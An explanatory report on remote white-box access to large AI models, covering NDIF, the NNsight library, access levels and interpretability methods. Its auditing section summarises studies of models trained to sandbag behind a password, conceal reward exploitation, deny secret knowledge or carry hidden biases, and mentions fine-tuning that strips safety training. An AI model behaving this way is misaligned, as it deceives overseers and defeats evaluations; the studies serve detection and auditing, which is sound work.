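# Remote white-box access to large AI models for researchers: how it works and who gets it

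## What access to a model's internals means

Remote white-box access lets a researcher read and change the internal computations of an AI model that runs on somebody else's computers. People who work on interpretability, the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs, need this access for much of their work, as do some of the outside evaluators who test models for dangerous behaviour. Few of them can arrange it on their own. Many frontier models (the most capable at a given time) are closed, which means the developer keeps the files and outsiders can use the model only through a service. Other developers publish the files for anyone to download, which makes a model open-weight even if the data and training code are not public. But the largest open-weight models need machines that most university laboratories do not have. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded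 service, hosts open-weight models for researchers who lack those machines.

### One prompt, from text to probabilities

A language model is a long calculation that uses a fixed set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which define the model together with its architecture (the sequence of operations). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

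Suppose a user types "The capital of France is". Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of several thousand numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, more than a hundred of them in some large models. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the list at each position separately. In the usual design each part adds its result to what was there before. If hₖ is the list at one position after layer k, then

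hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where aₖ comes from the attention part and mₖ from the MLP. All of these intermediate values are activations. The weights are the same for every prompt, while the activations belong to this one prompt and vanish after the run unless somebody saves them. A saved activation is also hard to read, being thousands of numbers without labels. One common aid is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features that people can try to interpret.

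After the last layer the model computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits z into output probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the only candidates are "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The user sees only the chosen tokens.

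Running a model does not produce gradients unless someone requests them. The researcher first chooses a quantity, such as the loss −log p("Paris"), which is small when the model gives "Paris" a high probability. The gradient is how much that quantity would change for a small change in a weight or an activation. For the three logits above, it is −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so a small increase in the "Paris" logit lowers the loss. A backward pass then uses the chain rule to work back through the layers and compute the gradient for every activation and weight. Training requires this backward pass, but answering a user's question does not, so a service that only answers questions does not need to run it.

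In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's internal values during a run to test what those values cause. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, sketches all of this in a few lines of code. The script gives the prompt "hello" to an imaginary model with a trillion parameters. It overwrites the MLP's output at layer k with the researcher's own data, saves an attention map from the same layer, reads the final logits and requests a gradient. NNsight is an open-source Python library for writing such experiments and running them on a local or remote model.

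### The levels of access

AI researchers took the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added a fourth category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a developer built and deployed a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses all four in a table. The middle column below follows that table, and the right-hand column applies each category to the prompt about France.

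| Level | What Brundage and colleagues include | What it yields for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and analysing the outputs | The answer "Paris", as many times as the user asks |
| Grey-box | Partial visibility, such as chain-of-thought, sampling probabilities or some activation patterns | Also the figures 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and perhaps the activations of one layer |
| White-box | Full activations, weights and architecture | Every hₖ and every weight, and so the means to compute gradients and intervene |
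| Outside-the-box | Training data and details, source code, documentation, logs, "helpful-only" models, custom fine-tuning, organisational records | The training documents that mention Paris, and the developer's own test results |

Chain-of-thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, and a "helpful-only" model is a variant without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Each of the first three levels includes the ones before it. Outside-the-box access is independent of them. An auditor could read all of a company's training documentation without seeing any activations, and a student who downloads an open-weight model may have access to every activation but not know what data the model was trained on.

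White-box access properly means the ability to read and change a model's activations, gradients and weights. The white-box row omits gradients and changes to the model, but Casper and colleagues include both, and experimental work requires them.

Sources disagree on what these labels cover. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, and as white-box access only when the evaluator can also choose the loss function. Brundage and colleagues put fine-tuning outside the box. Their table also puts training data outside the box, but the glossary of the same report lists it under white-box access, as do Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in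 *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, uses "grey-box access" to mean the logs, prompts and tool records of a firm that deploys someone else's model, with no access to internals.

An offer of "grey-box access" could therefore include some activations or none. Hurel and colleagues want the field to agree on common terms, which would help. Until then, a researcher weighing an offer learns more by asking which operations it permits than from the label. Casper and colleagues match techniques to access in roughly this way: some attacks need only a model's output probabilities, others need gradients, and interpretability work on internal mechanisms needs weights and activations.

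### Depth and custody

How deeply a user can access a model is a separate question from who holds its weights, even though the white-box row lists the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for cases where the user can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison, this allows every attack, interpretability method and kind of fine-tuning that full white-box access allows. They still class it as a very light shade of grey, which is defensible for security but a little misleading about the science, since the experiments are the same.

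The equivalence holds in principle, but someone has to build each operation into the interface, and users cannot perform any operation the host left out.

Custody also matters because a developer that publishes weights cannot take them back. Bau points to the image generator Stable Diffusion, which people used to make child sexual abuse material after its release and which its developer had no practical way to recall. Researchers without their own copy, however, depend on a host that can change or withdraw the model. Brundage and colleagues list problems evaluators face when using company interfaces: very low rate limits, mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results, and providers that swap in a weaker or compressed version under heavy load without saying so. A host that serves researchers can avoid much of this by fixing the version it runs, but its users still have to trust that it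 has done so.

Four common arrangements differ on both counts.

| Arrangement | Depth of access | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial chat service | Black-box | The developer |
| Downloaded open-weight model | White-box, if the user can run it | The user, and anyone else who wants them |
| Open-weight model hosted for researchers, as at NDIF | White-box, within what the interface supports | The host, though public copies exist |
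| Closed model opened remotely to selected outsiders | Set by agreement, anywhere up to white-box | The developer |

The chat service gives less access than it may seem to, because its users do not interact with the model alone. Hurel and colleagues distinguish a model, the trained network, from a system, an application that combines the network with safety filters and a user interface. A user whose request is refused often cannot tell whether the model or a filter refused it.

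The last row was close to empty until recently. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, received access to model internals, and that even the deeper pilots they knew of consisted of testing through an interface, plus some documents and a staff interview. Two agreements from autumn 2026 go further. In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excluded the model architecture, so it was not full white-box access by Brundage and colleagues' definition, and "employee-level" is better read as describing its breadth. In November OpenAI signed with four assessors, including the interpretability firm Goodfire, which is to analyse model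 internals. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the deal fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Goodfire's role is closer to the subject of this report than METR's because it involves an outsider working on the internals of a closed model.

### Structured access

Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) introduced it as a way to deploy AI safely. The developer controls how users interact with the system, which is meant to stop them from using it to cause harm and from getting around the restrictions by modifying the system or building a similar one. To prevent harmful use, the developer applies what Shevlane calls use controls, which can be part of the software (a model that never learned a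 dangerous skill) or the procedure (vetting users, monitoring queries and limiting their number). To prevent users from getting around the restrictions, the developer applies modification and reproduction controls, the simplest of which is keeping the weights on its own servers. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an interface starting in 2020.

Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a file of weights is both information that people can copy and a tool that does things when it runs. People debating responsible publication had mostly asked which information to release. Shevlane thought that question could never have a good answer for a technology with both harmful and beneficial uses, because no partial disclosure enables only the beneficial ones. He cites DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried about offensive output and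 so published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, and the rest couldn't use it at all. If developers instead provide access to the tool without releasing the weights, they can set conditions on its use, and later tighten them or revoke access.

Shevlane recognizes that this would shut out researchers who need the internals, and he suggests two remedies. An outside researcher could upload an analysis program, which the developer would run on the model before sending back the results. Or the interface could give approved researchers deeper access in return for a promise not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. He leaves open how deep this access could go without revealing too much, and whether it could reach single neurons or only whole layers. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI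 Models* also proposes special logins for researchers, and Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, ask what "minimal sufficient access" for outside research would include. Shevlane suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, in reply to the objection that all this leaves the developer deciding who may do what.

He also suggested a central hub that would host models for developers without the means to run such a service. NDIF resembles that hub, and Bau calls NNsight a structured access interface, but the purpose has shifted from protecting models to serving users who cannot run them. There is little to protect in an open-weight model, since anyone can download the files.

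### Why open-weight does not mean usable

At half precision, a common format for running large models, each parameter takes two bytes. Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from Meta that Bau names as one NDIF would serve, has 405 billion parameters, so its weights fill about 810 gigabytes of memory. A widely used data-centre graphics processor (GPU) of 2024 held 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes eleven of them. Saving activations takes additional memory. Fine-tuning all of the weights by the most common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 6.5 terabytes in total.

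Besides paying for the processors, researchers have to split a model of that size across several machines and adapt any experiment code written for a single GPU. Compressing the weights to four bits per parameter would shrink them to roughly 200 gigabytes, but researchers would then be studying a slightly altered model, which is a problem for some questions. In July 2024, Bau said most academics could not work with open models above about 100 billion parameters. That threshold has probably risen, since newer processors have more memory.

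*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats providing computing resources and providing outside access to models as separate problems. Publishing a model's weights solves only the second. Renting an open-weight model from a commercial host doesn't help much, because an ordinary hosting service returns only text and perhaps some probabilities. A researcher who relies on such a service can therefore have only black-box access to a model, even though its weights are public.

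## What researchers can learn only from the internals

Most experiments on a model's internals combine a few operations. The table lists the question researchers use each operation to answer and the minimum access it requires.

| Operation | Question | Least access |
|---|---|---|
| Reading activations with a probe | Does the model hold this piece of information at this layer? | Reading activations |
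| Patching activations between runs | Which part of the calculation carries the information that decides the answer? | Reading and changing activations |
| Steering | Does pushing the activations in a chosen direction change the model's behaviour? | Changing activations throughout an answer |
| Gradient attribution | Which of many thousands of places deserve a closer look? | Activations and a backward pass |
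| Editing weights | Does changing this part of the network change a particular fact or skill? | Changing weights |
| Fine-tuning | What can the model do that it does not normally show? | A training interface, which need not reveal the weights |

### How the operations work

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In the simplest kind,

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one position and σ turns the sum into a probability. The researcher runs the model on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and trains only w and b. If the probe then sorts new examples correctly, the information is present in h, though the model may make no use of it. The researcher doesn't have to see the activations to do this. Bucknall and Trager note in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that an interface could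 let users train a probe without showing them the values.

A related technique, the logit lens, needs no training. The researcher takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's own final scoring step to them, as if the calculation had ended there. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a test on a model that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word often had a high probability in the middle-to-late layers.

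Researchers use patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, to test whether the model uses a piece of information. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The researchers run it on two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". At one early layer of the second run, they replace the activations at the end of "Louvre" with those from the end of "Colosseum". The model then answers "Rome" instead of "Paris". So the copied activations contain enough information about the building to determine the answer, and the later layers use it. Researchers can repeat the swap at other layers and positions to trace how the information moves through the model. In a cruder version, ablation, they set some activations to zero or to their average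 and record what the model then gets wrong.

Steering also changes activations, but it uses a general direction instead of copying activations from another run. Researchers commonly compute this direction, a vector v, by subtracting the activations for one kind of prompt from those for its opposite, such as dishonest answers from honest ones. They then replace h with h + αv while the model writes, where α sets the strength. Sometimes changing a few numbers is enough to steer the output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in a middle layer of the same Llama model to a high value, and it completed "The truth is the" with a word like "lie".

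Patching everything is slow. A model with 100 layers and a prompt of 20 tokens offers 2,000 places to patch, each needing its own run. Attribution patching estimates all 2,000 effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass:

effect ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h

Here h and h′ are the activations at one place in the two runs, and m is the quantity of interest, such as the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". The formula treats m as a linear function of the activations, which is inaccurate for some large changes, so researchers check the leading candidates by actually patching them. Gradients also guide searches for inputs that make a model fail. Casper and colleagues note that several of the strongest attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. The attackers searched for a prompt that worked on an open-weight model, then tried it on the closed ones.

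An edit to the weights persists across runs, unlike a patch, which lasts for only one. One common edit changes a layer's weights from W to W′ = W + uvᵀ, where v responds to the activations for "Louvre" and u changes the layer's output when they occur. The researcher can then check whether the model gives the new answer to reworded questions about the Louvre while its answers about other museums stay the same. A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer stored the fact, because a strong enough change to one layer might override a fact stored in another.

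Fine-tuning changes many weights at once. Safety researchers mainly use it to look for abilities that a developer's training has suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several papers in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning has recovered an ability or taught a new one. An ability that appears after one example was probably there already, but after thousands of examples the researcher may have taught it to the model.

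### The case for access in 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager studied what access to models safety researchers used. They gathered 66 papers, starting with work published since 2020 by five organisations (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture) and adding papers that cited it. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

Twenty-five of the papers were on interpretability. Fourteen of those studied a model that belonged to the researchers' own organisation, nine studied open-source models and two used a mixture. None relied only on a company's interface, whereas five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety did. Because the search began with industry publications, the sample can show what access each kind of research required, but not how common each kind was.

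Seven interviewees, all mainly in academia, said they often chose projects based on the access they had. Eight interviewees said they lacked basic information about the models they were testing. Bucknall and Trager give the example of an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had received no such training. To avoid that mistake, the author needed a sentence of documentation rather than white-box access.

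The interviewees also thought that sampling was enough for many evaluations, if they could afford enough queries. So Bucknall and Trager recommended a fairly modest research interface, with output probabilities, stable model versions, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes and better documentation. They did not include reading and changing activations among the core features. Researchers agreed that mature interpretability methods would be valuable for safety evaluations, but disagreed about how attainable such methods were.

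Casper and colleagues asked for much more the following year, this time for auditors, who judge whether a particular system is safe. Their central argument was that a harmful output shows that a system can fail, but finding none is little evidence that it is safe, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of possible inputs. Developers who know the test can also train a model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault, and a model's own account of its reasons is often inaccurate.

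Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is one example. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't seem to. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative. That standard is hard to meet, because a capable model will almost certainly register something the user has just said. Even if a classifier fails, the information may still be present, because the auditor may have looked at the wrong layer or used too simple a classifier.

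Casper and colleagues reviewed existing research and did not directly compare auditors with different levels of access. Some of their best evidence for gradient-based attacks comes from image models, where such attacks are easier, and they acknowledge that several black-box attacks on language models were competitive. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, and that its results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. But that guarantee fails if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The two papers do not really conflict over the minimum, because the 2024 paper also considers when auditors need more access.

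### What happened when auditors had different access

Since 2025 several groups have tested the claim directly, using models in which they had planted something to find.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data discovered the secret, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The result fits what Casper and colleagues predicted, but it rests on one model and one unsuccessful team. It also doesn't show how much of the three teams' success came from the weights and how much from the data. A team that can search the training documents for strange content may not need the activations.

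In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested one team with two levels of access. Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. In the first phase, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but could not train the models or compute gradients. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. In the second phase, it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. It got two right, fewer than the two and a half that coin-tossing would average.

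The separate techniques did better than the team. Probes correctly signalled deception in one sandbagger across many tasks and were considerably more effective than the black-box methods, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer brought out the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some honest models, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. That matters little to a developer who only wants the true score before release, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a precaution. The team's gain of one model between phases is weaker evidence, because the team had also had more time with the same five models. Charnock and colleagues treat time as part of an evaluator's access, alongside the model and information about it, and the effects of time and model access are hard to separate here.

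Black-box tools did better in two other comparisons. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A second, smaller model tried to guess it using each technique. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, both white-box techniques, consistently improved its guesses. But a black-box technique gave the best results in every setting. It was either prefilling, where the investigator writes the opening of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and lets the model finish, or having the model write the user's next message instead of its own.

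*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger test. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour had four models, which combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model. The agent could always chat with the model, had at most one extra tool, and ended by making ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated the investigation 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

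| What the agent had | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model matters a great deal. It wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. When the agent used the same three black-box techniques without the helper, it succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than with chat alone. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those false reports.

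As a group, white-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the average by three to four points. But black-box tools barely helped on the hardest group either, and no tool beat plain chat there by more than 2.1 points.

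Results for individual behaviours vary just as much. In one set of runs, an agent with only chat access recognised a bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 15 with prefilling and a helper model. No white-box tool exposed another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Having the model write user messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the simulated users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. In a third case, the autoencoder pointed to programming problems and their input formats, which were close to the planted fault (faking solutions by writing in the answers to the tests), but the agent still failed to identify the fault.

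These numbers count against the claim that auditors always do better with white-box tools, but they don't show that internals are useless to auditors. None of the tool sets included gradients or fine-tuning, which worked best against sandbagging. Three of the five white-box tools gave the agent only filtered readings from 50 generic prompts, and the two steering tools worked on whatever questions the agent came up with. The black-box tools that did best had a helper model to do the routine work. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that this kind of support matters as much as the underlying technique, and that the gap may shrink as agents improve.

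The studies also planted different kinds of behaviour. In AuditBench, the behaviours appear in the models' output when they are given the right prompt, so an investigator with more and better prompts will find more of them. Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers imitated a weaker model, and their answers looked like those of a model that really was weaker unless the tester happened to enter the password. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies, though nobody has tested both kinds of target with the same tools and investigators.

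The black-box methods that performed best also need more than a chat window. Prefilling, raw completion and writing the user's side of a conversation all require control over the text around a message, and Cywiński and colleagues consider at least the last of these non-standard. Giving evaluators these controls would take little effort and reveal no activations, so for auditing alone they may be the first thing to ask for.

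None of this applies to the questions in the first table. Prompting a model won't show which layer carries the information that the Louvre is in Paris. Researchers who study mechanisms cannot do their work without access to the internals.

### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure how far research on the internals of open-weight models lagged behind the models available. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability. They excluded papers without model experiments, those published before 2019, and those that studied only closed models, custom models or models that were not transformers (the standard design for language models). For each of the remaining 184 papers, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning.

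Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. By 2024 the best open-weight models scored above 70%. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in a research paper in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues infer that engineering and infrastructure hold researchers back, since more capable models were available to download.

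The survey is a useful picture of the field up to 2024, but it has several weaknesses. All its papers come from one reading list. MMLU is an old test that no longer distinguishes between leading models. Some models, mostly of an early type that does not generate text, had no MMLU score, so the researchers gave each one the score of the model nearest in size. The survey also excludes papers that studied only closed models, so it misses much of the work companies do on their own models. The inference about causes is open to doubt, since a researcher may choose a small model because it is enough to answer the question and makes thousands of patching runs practical. The paper also introduces NDIF, so its authors had a reason to find a gap.

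Some groups have since used larger models. Taylor and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues used 70-billion-parameter Llama models, as did Cywiński and colleagues in one of their three settings. Those teams include staff from Anthropic and the UK government's institute, so their choice is weak evidence of what an ordinary university laboratory can run.

### Whether small models are enough

If the basic mechanisms are the same at every size, the gap hardly matters. This argument has some merit, because researchers can develop a patching method or a better probe on a model that fits on one processor, and small models keep improving. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues accept that capable smaller models, such as the 34-billion-parameter Yi and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2, are part of the solution.

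A researcher can't study how a model does a task that the model can't do. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees gave the example of telling a model that x and y stand for certain words and then using the letters in their place. GPT-4 managed this easily in 2023, while open models of about 20 billion parameters struggled, and the interviewee wondered whether it was worth explaining the mechanism of a task the model kept failing. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in larger models. Casper and colleagues note that some of those abilities may have seemed to emerge more suddenly than they did because of how researchers scored them. We also can't infer much from a 2023 example about what small models can do now. But the newest abilities will usually appear first in the largest models, and safety researchers often care most about those abilities. One example is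 detecting when it is being tested, which is hard to study in a model too weak to do it.

The auditing experiments don't show whether a result found in a small model holds in a large one, and AuditBench gives a reason for caution. Its main targets share one base model of one size, yet changing only the training turned helpful white-box tools into harmful ones. If results don't carry over between two versions of the same model, researchers shouldn't assume that they carry over from 8 billion parameters to 400 billion. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their targets based on Qwen 3 14B, which others could use to compare sizes, but the two base models come from different families, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of scale. A better test would repeat one experiment on several sizes from a single family, including the largest, which someone would have to host.

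### Whether waiting is enough

The other objection is that negotiating with a company for access to a closed model's internals may be pointless when researchers could soon download an equally capable model. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months.

For general research on how capable models work, the objection is largely right. A four-month delay is short compared with the time it takes to plan and publish a study, and other groups can repeat the work if anyone can download the model. The objection also strengthens the case for services that host open-weight models, because few laboratories can load the models themselves.

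An auditor has to report on a company's new model before its release, so studying the internals of a different model is no substitute. How far one model lags another in ability also doesn't show how similar their internals are. Two models with the same test scores may have had different data and different safety training, and in AuditBench, differences in training alone determined which tools worked.

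Outside researchers also need access to a closed model's internals to check research findings about them. In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper on a global workspace in its own model, a term from cognitive science for a limited store whose contents become available to the rest of the mind. Outside researchers can look for something similar in open-weight models. Finding it would make the idea more plausible as a general fact about language models, but if they don't find it, they can't tell whether Anthropic was mistaken or the two models differ. To check the original claim, they would have to read and change activations in the model that Anthropic studied.

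## How an experiment runs on a model hosted elsewhere

A researcher using a hosted model writes the experiment on their own computer, sends the host a description of it and gets back the values they chose to keep. They never log in to the machines that run the model. In one experiment short enough to follow from beginning to end, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues altered three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which led it to complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie".

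### What the user writes

NNsight extends PyTorch, an open-source framework that many AI researchers use to build and run neural networks. According to NDIF's *NNsight*, a page for new users, a researcher first installs the library and registers for a free key. The hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. The core of the example, lightly adapted, is three lines of Python:

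```
with llama.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = llama.output.save()
```

Here `neurons` holds three positions (394, 5490 and 8929), and `mlp` refers to the last step of the MLP in layer 16. Numbering starts at zero, so this is the seventeenth of the model's 32 layers. An MLP in this model expands the list at each token from 4,096 numbers to 14,336, which are the neurons, and then compresses it again. The second line of code sets the three chosen neurons to 10 at the last token of the prompt, just before the compression, and the third line keeps the model's output. After the block, ordinary Python on the user's computer picks the token with the highest score and prints it.

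NNsight downloads only the model's configuration to the user's computer, not the weights, and builds a "meta" version that has the right layers and shapes but no numbers in them. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the lines inside the block are recorded rather than calculated. `llama.output` stands for a value that does not exist yet, and NNsight records whatever the user does with it. Before the job joins a queue, NNsight can also use the shapes to do a dry run with stand-in data, which catches mistakes such as adding two lists of different lengths.

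The developers discuss the design in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on a PyTorch developer forum. They considered the style of Penzai, a similar Google DeepMind library for another framework, but chose a block of code because they thought it was easier to use and would let people write complicated edits in readable PyTorch.

### The intervention graph

NNsight turns the recorded steps into an intervention graph. The definition starts from the model's own computation graph, which breaks the calculation into values and operations:

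C = (V, A, E)

V is the set of values, A is the set of operations (in NNsight, the modules of the model) and E is the set of arrows between them. Each arrow runs from a value to an operation that uses it, or from an operation to the value it produces. The graph is acyclic, meaning the arrows never form a loop, so the computer can always find an order to run the operations in.

The user's edit is a second graph of the same kind, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows join it to the model:

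- getters, 𝒢 ⊆ V × A′, which carry a value from the model into one of the user's operations
- setters, 𝒮 ⊆ V′ × A, which carry a value from the user's graph into one of the model's operations

In the example, a getter takes the 14,336 neurons just before the last step of the MLP. The user's operation overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the altered list to the last step in place of the original. The line that saves the output adds another small graph, which has a getter but no setter because saving changes nothing in the model. Together, these additions form the intervention graph. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call joining this graph to the model's graph "interleaving."

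The combined graph of the model and the edit must have no cycles. If an edit has a getter from vᵢ to a′ⱼ and a setter from v′ₖ to aₗ, there must be no path from aₗ back to vᵢ, and none from v′ₖ back to a′ⱼ. The first condition means that an edit can't read a value that depends on the operation it changes. For example, a user can't set neurons in layer 16 according to the output of layer 20, because layer 20 can't run until layer 16 has finished. The second condition rules out cycles within the user's own calculation.

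The example changes layer 16 and then reads the model's output, which depends on layer 16. It still passes this test because the output is only saved, not used in the edit. A researcher who wants layer 20 to influence layer 16 can run the model twice, saving layer 20's value in the first run and inserting it at layer 16 in the second.

### From the laptop to the server and back

When the block ends, NNsight serializes the graph, writing it out in JSON, a text format for structured data, and sends it to NDIF. The file is small because it contains the names of operations, the places where they attach and constants such as the number 10, but no activations or weights from the hosted model. If the user removes `remote=True`, the same graph runs on their own machine.

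NDIF's web server puts the request in a queue, and a router passes it to processors that have already loaded the right model's weights. The server attaches each of the user's operations to the module it refers to and runs the prompt. When the calculation reaches the MLP in layer 16, the server makes the change and then runs the remaining layers.

A model such as Llama 3.1 405B is too large for one processor, so NDIF divides its weights into shards. Each shard calculates part of a layer's output. This could make experiments awkward to write, because the neurons a researcher wants to study may be on different shards. Suppose NDIF split the 8B model, which fits on one processor, into four shards. Each shard would hold 3,584 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer, and neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 would be on three different shards.

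NDIF users don't need to know this. Every shard receives the whole intervention graph and waits until the others have it too. When the run reaches a point the user wants to read or change, the shards combine their parts into the full list, apply the user's operations and split it up again. The code for a model on one processor therefore also works for a model spread over many, with some extra traffic within the cluster.

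The first shard collects the saved values, puts them in a store on the web server and notifies the user's computer, which downloads them. The server has already deleted the other values during the run to free memory. It counts how many later operations still need each value in the user's graph and deletes the value when the count reaches zero. Calling `.save()` adds an operation that never releases its value, so the count stays above zero and the server keeps the value.

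NDIF relies on the download at the start to check that a user may work with the model. NNsight has to fetch the model's configuration from Hugging Face, the site that distributes many open-weight models, where developers such as Meta control access to their files. This check is reasonable for a model whose weights are already public, but it would be weak protection for a closed model because it depends on what happens on the user's computer.

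The JSON file also records the intervention, so another group could store the file and run it again without rebuilding the first group's software, as long as the host still offers the same model and accepts the same format.

### How much data has to travel

The third line of the example is wasteful because the user wants one word, but the output includes a score for each of about 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. At two bytes per score, that is roughly a quarter of a megabyte per position. If the user picked the highest-scoring token inside the block and saved only that, the server would return a single number.

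With a short prompt this hardly matters, but bigger experiments can become impractical. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and the output of each is a list of 16,384 numbers per token. At two bytes a value, saving every layer's output takes

126 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.1 MB per token

or about 413 GB for 100,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of a novel. The table compares that with smaller requests on the same text. The times assume 60 megabytes a second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests.

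| What the user saves | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| The output of all 126 layers | 413 GB | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| The output of one layer | 3.3 GB | 55 seconds |
| One probe score per token | 0.2 MB | A few milliseconds |
| The direction of one trained probe | 33 KB | Less than a millisecond |

The last row is possible because the user can train the probe on the server. NNsight lets the user group many runs into a session, which it sends as one request. For each batch of text, the server runs the model, applies the probe to the chosen layer, computes the error and adjusts the probe. The activations never leave the cluster, and the user downloads 16,384 numbers at the end.

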